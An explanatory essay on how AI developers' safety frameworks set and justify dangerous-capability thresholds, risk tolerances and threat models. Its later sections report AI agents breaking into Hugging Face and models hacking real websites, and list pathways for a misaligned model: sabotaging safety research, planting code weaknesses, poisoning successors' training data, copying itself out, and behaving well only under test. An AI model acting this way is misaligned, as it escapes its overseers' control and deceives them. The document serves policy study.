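# How frontier AI safety frameworks define and justify dangerous-capability thresholds

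## What a capability threshold is and what it is for

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The first such policy, Anthropic (2023), gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of severe harm. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a model would pose too much risk without added safeguards. A common example is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further.

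### The if-then rule

A capability threshold is the condition in an if-then rule. If a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and if Y is not ready, the developer holds back release or further development until it is. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a full example. In that example, the threshold is crossed when a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The hypothetical person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise; "substantial" means something like more than 10 percent.

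Once a model reaches that point, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can run a copy and strip out its safeguards. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor store it.

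The case for writing such rules in advance is that AI abilities arrive unpredictably. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2023) compared AI to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. He said that developers could predict general improvement but not when a particular skill would appear.

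People who disagree about the risk can also accept a conditional rule more easily than a ban or a complete lack of restrictions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and aimed it both at people who wanted a moratorium and at people who thought it too early to worry. If the dangerous ability never appears, the rule requires little beyond the testing, though METR added the proviso that the tests have to be accurate enough. Such a rule is also meant to make companies plan ahead. The retrospective *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who developed the idea with METR, lists first the hope that these policies would be "forcing functions", because a company that may not train its next model without certain protections has a strong reason to build them.

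OpenAI applied a rule of this kind to its model Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human guidance. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned run. Those steps were also a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were now sufficient.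 It released Astra on 3 September, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). The rule thus delayed work before OpenAI had confirmed the capability, but OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient.

The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends if-then rules for discrete catastrophes that a developer can prevent in advance, not for harms that build up over many small incidents. Competition is a harder problem, because the world may end up no safer if one developer stops and the others carry on. METR therefore suggested from the start that a developer could make an exception and continue past its own limits because of what rivals were doing, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

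The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July separately lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry beside each threshold. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in certain cases, for instance if it has a clear lead over all competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not honour, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

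### From tolerable harm to proof that safeguards work

A capability threshold is one step in a longer process of reasoning. Parents with a toddler and a garden pond follow the same steps, usually without noticing.

The parents will accept bruises and muddy clothes, but they want the chance of a drowning to be as close to zero as they can get it. Their risk tolerance is the most risk they will accept, stated as a severity of harm together with a probability. Next they work out how a drowning would happen: the child opens the back door, crosses the lawn while nobody is looking, and falls in. This is a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a given harm, through which steps, and (in the AI case) where a model would help. The parents can use it to decide which of the child's many new abilities to worry about. Talking plays no part in the drowning, but opening the back door is the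 first step, so "can open the back door without help" becomes the capability threshold.

The parents want to know that the child has crossed the capability threshold before they find the door open, so they look for an indicator, a measurable sign of the ability, such as whether the child can reach the handle. This is a rule-out test, because a child who can't reach the handle can't open the door, but one who can reach it may still lack the grip to turn it. Cautious parents act as soon as the child can reach. Their safety margin is the distance between the point at which they act and the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

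The parents' mitigation objective is then that the child cannot get to the water unsupervised, even with the door open. This describes an outcome, which a fence or a rigid cover over the pond might achieve. "Put up a fence" would be a worse objective, because a fence with a gap would satisfy it. The parents also have to set an assurance target, which is how much proof they want before they relax. For example, they might insist that the child and an inventive older cousin spend an afternoon trying to get through the gate and fail. Some chance of an accident will remain, and the parents should compare this residual risk with the tolerance they began with.

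Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Google also sets "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests, with a margin meant to trigger an alert if the model might cross the real threshold before the next assessment. If a model does cross the real threshold, Google requires a safety case before external release, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a given use. The framework is weakest on risk tolerance. It asks that safeguards bring risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk" without stating what level is acceptable.

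A would-be attacker already has textbooks, search engines and other companies' models, so developers speak of a model's uplift. Uplift is how much the model raises an actor's chance of success, or cuts the time or cost, compared with a baseline of the tools and help the actor would have without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the baseline for biological and chemical weapons at the tools available in 2021, so it stays fixed as AI improves. A related idea, marginal risk, covers only what a model adds to existing dangers, including those from competitors' models. Google allows marginal risk to count when it decides whether a release is acceptable, because releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already public. Each release in a series can add little marginal risk even when the total increase in risk since 2021 is large.

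### Why developers chose capability

Developers could have based their thresholds on something other than capabilities. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, compares four candidates.

The simplest kind of threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a large model may be harmless. The Forum considers compute thresholds useful at best as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

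At the other extreme, a risk threshold caps the probability of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators set one when they limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Of all the kinds of threshold, this one connects most directly to what people care about. But aviation regulators have decades of accident data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have neither. Someone would also have to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable, and the Forum doubts that companies should decide that among themselves.

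To use outcome thresholds, as Meta does, a developer lists intolerable results and the scenarios that lead to them, then asks whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise, because capabilities are closer to the harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. They are still a proxy, since the danger from a given ability depends on the world around the model. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's example, a biological weapon might be out of reach even for someone with expert advice if suppliers of synthetic DNA restricted access tightly enough. A capability threshold therefore rests on assumptions about outside defences, and it can become too strict or too lax when those defences change. That is one reason to ask developers for the reasoning behind a threshold as well as the threshold itself, as a second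 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, on the components of frameworks, does.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general proposal a week later. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind had its own framework by the summer of 2024.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. According to the UK government, they also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Under the commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment paper reproduces, each company is to explain how it decided on its thresholds. Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment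 to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, but METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists some of them, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having no framework. California, New York and the European Union have built on the voluntary policies and now require the largest developers to have similar frameworks.

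### Different names for the same thing

Each company has its own vocabulary, which makes the frameworks look less alike than they are.

| Developer | Name for the threshold | What follows when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High; Critical | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Protection for the weights, and a safety case before external release |
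| Anthropic | Capability threshold | The company's own planned safeguards, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds | At critical, a stop to development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Appropriate safeguards |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Other companies use the same words differently. A model that made it much easier for people with little skill to produce a known biological weapon would be critical under Microsoft's framework but High under OpenAI's. The equivalent term in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers is "systemic risk tier".

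Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) causes the most confusion. The company modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. At first, it described both a class of models and the protections they needed, but since October 2024 it has meant only the protections. "ASL-3" therefore refers to the protections required if a model reaches the relevant capability threshold, not to the threshold itself.

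### Too vague, or too high

A threshold can fail because nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. After two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, the main example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

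The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it lost the ability to persuade others, because a developer that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors or governments to act. Part of the problem comes from the science of testing, so more precise wording alone would not have fixed it.

A threshold can also be perfectly clear but protect nobody. Suppose the parents had chosen "can unlock the front door with a key". Any two observers would agree on whether the child could do it, but the child could have drowned two years earlier. Anthropic's threshold for automated research may have a similar problem. One way for models to meet it is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That is fairly definite, but a model that could replace half of them might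 already speed up AI development considerably, and Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

A threshold that is too high is harder to notice than a vague one. People disagree about a vague threshold whenever a model comes near it, but when a threshold is too high, model after model tests below it, and the scores may all be correct. Finding the mistake requires going back to the threat model and asking how much harm a model could do before reaching the threshold.

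## Deciding how much risk is too much

Whether a capability threshold is too high depends on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two developers agree on every fact about biological weapons, including that a model able to coach a novice through a whole attack would raise the yearly chance of mass casualties by 1 in 1,000, and that a model able to help with only half the steps would raise it by 1 in 100,000. One developer sets its threshold at coaching a novice through the whole attack, and the other sets it at helping with half the steps. They differ only in the risk they will accept, so no experiment could settle their disagreement.

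A developer that sets a capability threshold accepts whatever risk a model poses just below it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The company accepts this risk even if it never wrote the number down.

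### Two ways to state a tolerance

Koessler and colleagues, who were working at GovAI, discuss two forms of risk threshold. If S is the severity of harm and the period is one year, they are:

- a cap on the total: P(harm of at least S, with the model) ≤ p
- a cap on the increase: P(harm of at least S, with the model) − P(harm of at least S, without the model) ≤ d

Suppose the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does more than $10 billion of damage is 20 percent without a new model and 21 percent with it. The model would meet a cap of 25 percent on the total risk but exceed a cap of half a percentage point on the increase. If the total cap were 10 percent, the risk would already exceed it, even without the model. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to cap the increase where AI worsens an existing danger. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a model escaping human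 control, the chance without any AI is zero, so the two caps are equivalent.

The increase has to be absolute, measured in percentage points. In the paper's example, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Someone also has to decide whether the world "without the model" includes competitors' models.

Either form also needs a defined scope. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. If a developer kept the same limit for each scenario while dividing a danger into more scenarios, it would allow more total risk. The period matters too. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's planning cycle, but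 it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are, in theory, a better guide than capability thresholds because they concern harm directly. They also let a developer treat different dangers consistently, for instance by setting the same limit on expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons. Capability thresholds chosen without such a shared limit may permit far more risk in one field than in another. A company that sets its risk limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

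The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, which work poorly for rare and extreme events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on how many people want to cause mass harm and how capable those people are. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates when a release depends on them.

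Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend estimating risk earlier. A developer or regulator first sets the risk threshold, then maps the paths from a model to harm, and then works out which capabilities would, without further safeguards, push the risk over that threshold. Those become the capability thresholds, and the developer bases its decisions on tests for them because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

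This gives outsiders time to examine the reasoning behind the estimate before a launch depends on it. It does not make the estimate more accurate, and the developer still needs the estimate to set the threshold and can still understate it. The paper also suggests asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a weapon and releasing it, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

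The proposal has a large exception, because Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold that it found allows too much risk, either because the capability has great benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Some exception of this kind is reasonable because the estimates are so poor. But a company that is eager to release will usually find a reason to distrust an estimate, so the exception is only safe if someone outside the company can check the reasoning.

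### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known risk threshold. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so nobody can verify the figure with test flights.

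Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, and the aircraft can land with any one of them, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. To do this, engineers need to know how often each part fails and have good reason to think the failures are independent.

AI developers have neither. Their safeguards are unlikely to fail independently when someone is trying to defeat them, because an attacker who gets past one will look for a way past the next and may tell others how to do it. There is also no obvious equivalent of the flight hour for a general-purpose model, which might write a student's essay one minute and help with a cyberattack the next.

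The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, discussed the comparison with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at a summit in Paris in 2025. Their account of the workshop, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records the worry that AI systems are too new, too changeable and too general for such limits. It also records the reply that the nuclear industry was still new when it began to discuss thresholds. That is a good reason to start early with rough limits, but not to expect limits as precise as aviation's any time soon.

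Nuclear regulation is the more useful precedent. In Britain, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The limits differ by a factor of a hundred, which leaves some room for rough estimates. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals to help decide which new requirements to impose on power plants, and Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to use risk thresholds in much the same indirect way.

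Even industries with good data have no agreed safe level of risk that AI developers could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Severity figures without probabilities

AI developers have mostly stated how much harm they consider severe, but not what probability of that harm they would accept. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. That document sets the figure at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, in line with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. An attack that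 killed 60 people would meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in a draft framework of February 2025. Anthropic gave figures as examples in its first policy but has since moved away from them. In the April 2026 version, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats as one example. It declined to adopt any statutory definition there and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

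| Document | Severity | Stated limit on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in one incident | "Acceptable levels" |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | No number; covers "foreseeable and material" risks |
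| xAI, draft of February 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or $1 billion | No number |
| Anthropic, policy of April 2026 | No figure; existential threats or global destabilisation | "Reliably low", as a goal for the industry |

California needed a probability less than companies do, because its definition mainly determines which risks a developer's framework has to cover. A company deciding whether to release a model needs numbers for both the probability and the amount of harm.

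Unless companies state a probability, nobody can tell which is more cautious. One developer might accept a 1 in 100 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people, while another might accept only 1 in a million, and both could truthfully promise to keep the risk acceptable. The developer with the higher severity figure might even be stricter, if it tolerated only a tiny chance of thousands of deaths. Regulators in other industries often set severity and probability together. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident with 10 deaths a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, so for an accident that kills 1,000 people it is 1 in a billion.

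No one can calculate the combined risk that AI developers impose on society. If ten developers each accepted a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be nearly 10 percent. Few governments would accept that combined risk, even though each developer might consider its own share tolerable.

Leaving out likelihood can also make a threshold too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. A dangerous capability may pose little risk if the people who would misuse it cannot access it.

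OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its framework takes those estimates into account but does not state what probability would be too high. Anthropic publishes its assessments in words. A heading in its *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, rates a severe and pervasive hidden flaw in its models' goals "very unlikely". The same report raised the rating for a group of lesser hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The change shows that the risk went up, but not by how much or how close it now is to a level at which Anthropic would stop.

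There are reasonable arguments for stating risk tolerances in words rather than numbers. A limit of 1 in a million means little if nobody can tell whether a model's risk is 1 in a thousand or 1 in a billion, and participants in the Paris workshop warned that numbers can hide the value judgements behind them. But Koessler and colleagues also allow for ranges, such as a likelihood of 1 to 5 percent. Even with ranges that wide, readers could tell whether two companies mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable".

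### Who should decide

Companies now decide by default how much risk is acceptable. They know their models best, but they profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and that companies should do so in the meantime. A regulator would need considerable expertise to check the companies' estimates, and might have to make its own. It would also have to settle questions on which experts have no special authority, such as how much weight to give to future generations.

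Anthropic's own policy is close to this view. In April 2026 the company wrote that third parties should ideally govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It suggested that auditors and standards bodies could do this on a voluntary basis in the shorter term.

The best evidence on what experts think comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford University. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network, and 166 took part. The participants came in similar numbers from academia, government, business and civil society. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers also ran an open consultation, which drew 45 people.

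| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement in favour of companies alone setting thresholds scored lowest in the survey. The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). They wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) and civil society (1.28) more than from the general public (0.66), and some doubted that the public knew enough about the technology to contribute usefully.

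The results partly support Koessler and colleagues on the use of risk thresholds. Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but were evenly balanced on whether crossing one should trigger a strict rule (0.00). They gave only mild support to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which would reveal how much risk a company accepts. People from the private sector, who would have to take this step, were slightly against it (−0.08), while other participants were in favour (0.70).

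Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they are. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper whose proposals the survey tested. The most popular answer, a panel of many interests, is the least definite of the five, since it leaves open who decides when the members disagree. The experts were neutral about the option of governments and companies together, which came with an example in which governments set the outer bounds and companies set the individual thresholds. That is the most practical division of the work, because it leaves the judgement about acceptable harm to a public authority and the technical detail to the people who know the models.

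### Proposals for common limits in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

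Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted to work with the US government. According to 李's Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a White House effort to create a joint public and private body stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body's planned tasks include supporting outside tests before release, writing rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. It would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation, but the account does not list deciding on a tolerable level of risk among its tasks. Some people in the industry fear that the body could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

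A common standard would at least make the companies' promises comparable. But a body run by the largest developers has the same conflict of interest as a single company, and it resembles the arrangement the surveyed experts liked least.

Anthropic's chief executive and Microsoft have also called for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws built on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace of development at the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argued that some capabilities could become too consequential for private companies to decide on alone. It wants legislators to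 create powers in advance, starting with the power to demand information and escalating, if necessary, to the power to restrict computing power.

Under a confidential bill that Anthropic drafted and Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures are almost the same as those in SB 53, but here they would limit what the government may do. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how probable the harm had to be. If officials had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, they could not block a model with a 10 percent chance of causing one.

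## Building a threat model that shows which capability matters

A developer that sets a limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion still needs a threat model to work out which of a model's abilities to worry about. The method for building one comes from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two starting points. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe and ask how AI might help bring it about, or begin with something a model can do and ask how it might lead to harm. The Forum says that effective threat modelling typically does both. Analysts who consider only familiar catastrophes can miss a new kind of danger, while a search that starts only from abilities produces a long list without showing which ones matter.

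### From a harm to a missing ability

A threat model for a biological attack must start with a harm specific enough to trace, such as "an outbreak caused by a known pathogen" rather than "misuse of biology". The analyst then picks an actor and decides how much skill, money and time that actor has. For known weapons, Anthropic considers people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. In 2025 it also assumed they had funding and up to a year.

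Next, the analyst lists the stages between intention and harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists tasks that fall broadly into forming a plan, obtaining materials and equipment, designing the weapon and releasing it. At each stage, the analyst asks how many would-be attackers of this kind would fail today, and why. The stage that stops most of them is the bottleneck. The candidate for a capability threshold is whatever a model would have to do to get them past it.

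Suppose most novices would give up because their laboratory work fails and they cannot tell what went wrong. Patient expert coaching might help them, but textbook facts would not help much because they can already read the textbook. Amazon's threshold, which the Forum reproduces, accordingly concerns "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

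The bottleneck also explains why some serious threats get no threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic limited its weapons analysis to chemical and biological weapons, because nuclear and radiological attacks depend more on access to materials than on knowledge a model could provide. Anthropic also gives chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones, because it thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to notice the early ones.

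This depends on finding the right bottleneck, and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. If the main obstacle is skill that people learn at the laboratory bench and can't easily write down, a model that only gives advice removes less of it than its test scores suggest, but if hands-on skill matters little, models may already have removed most of the obstacle. Anthropic cites this dispute as one reason it is unsure how much risk its models pose. The Forum warns that information alone may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or materials, so it treats its novice threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or safeguards.

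### A cyberattack, from outcome to ability

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, gives one of the clearest published accounts of this chain. It starts from catastrophic outcomes because they change less than models' abilities do. For each threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome, it lists examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need.

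In Meta's first cyber outcome, AI substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, a model contributes substantially to a break-in at an organisation whose security is typical of its kind. The intruders get into the network, find sensitive data, gain wider permissions, move between machines and carry the data out. They might demand a ransom or steal a company's most valuable secrets. The attack takes much less money or time than it would without frontier AI.

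Four kinds of ability could make this possible. A model might run a whole intrusion in a well-defended corporate network without setting off alarms, or write malware that reliably evades common detection tools. It might send personalised deceptive emails on a massive scale with a high success rate, or map a complex network much faster than a professional could. Readers can follow the argument from the harm to the ability and object to a particular step.

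One objection is that the scenario doesn't specify an attacker. Meta's biological scenarios specify small groups with low or moderate skill, or well-resourced groups with high skill, but its cyber scenarios mostly specify savings in cost and time. A criminal gang that already breaks into companies would gain mainly by doing it more cheaply and more often, whereas an amateur would gain a new ability. Skill may not be the best way to sort attackers, though. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched real AI-enabled attacks to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques, and found patterns that cast doubt on technical sophistication as a measure of how much risk an attacker poses.

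Meta also looks for bottlenecks directly. One of its harder tests for this scenario is whether a model can automate any step that currently holds attackers back. For large-scale fraud, Meta's list of enabling capabilities includes moving stolen money through chains of accounts, a less obvious capability than writing convincing messages. Scam operations still do enough of this work by hand that it limits how much they can steal.

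xAI uses bottlenecks to decide where to put safeguards. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company promises to identify the critical steps in major misuse scenarios and to add layers of protection there, an approach it also described in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). For cyberattacks, the 2026 framework mentions four broad stages: reconnaissance, developing exploits, planning the operation and carrying out the campaign. xAI thinks that frontier models can already give meaningful uplift in all four. Its stages are coarser than Meta's, and xAI does not identify which one stops most attackers or how much help at any of them would be too much. The list is therefore more useful for placing safeguards than for setting a threshold.

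### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons because the people who would build them lack different kinds of expertise. A novice trying to build a known weapon lacks general expertise. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. That team would still need to recruit one of perhaps only hundreds of world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons when it can take that specialist's place, so that the team could design and deploy a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

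A model can therefore cross one threshold but not the other. In February, Anthropic was already applying its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.6 because of the danger from known weapons, but it judged that the model could not yet help a well-resourced team produce novel ones.

Anthropic revised the definition for novel weapons in May 2026. In 2025, its threshold for advanced weapons work also covered a model that greatly sped up existing processes, or sharply reduced technical barriers, for a moderately resourced state programme. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the shortage of specialists as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. His worry is fair because a team might find a route that does not need the specialist.

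### When the actor is the model

A misaligned model, meaning one that acts on goals its developers did not intend, could cause harm without a human attacker. Besides the model's skill, the analyst has to consider what it can access, whether it would tend to cause harm and whether anyone would notice.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with basic technical training | A well-funded team of scientists | The model itself |
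| Main obstacle | Lack of expertise | Lack of a world-leading specialist | Limited access, human oversight and limited stealth |
| Anthropic's threshold, in brief | Significant help with making and using a weapon | Ability to replace the specialist | Heavy reliance on a model with wide access and moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge |

Access depends on the company as much as on the model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic thought serious sabotage very unlikely from a model that could not reliably do complex technical work and that people supervised closely. It thought the harm "highly plausible" if companies routinely let models do major technical work with very little oversight, as they might a senior employee. The same model could therefore cross the threshold because its developer began to trust it more. Anthropic's table of thresholds allows for this with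 the heading "Capability or usage threshold".

The company lists eight pathways to harm. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy itself out of the company's control.

Meta's analysts found that many of the ways to lose control of an AI involve the same few safeguards failing, so Meta treats those failures as the outcomes to prevent. It currently covers two such failures, in which developers lose the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it in use. One capability that enables such failures is recognizing a test and behaving well until it ends. Meta avoids having to predict the final disaster by making the large assumption that a catastrophe would eventually follow a loss of control.

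Propensity, a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, has no close equivalent in a threat model for weapons, because a developer can assume that at least one of its many users will want to do harm. With a misaligned model, the developer can test for the motive. Meta measures tendencies such as deception because an ability to do harm does not show that a model is likely to use it. However, a model that recognises the test can hide the tendency. xAI, which considers exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", also measures deception.

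A model may also need less skill to go unnoticed than these threat models suggest, because its developer may not be looking. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic begins its case for low risk with the claim that its models probably lack strong covert abilities. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation the company's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed this only during a large review after the events at OpenAI.

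### Which harms get a threshold

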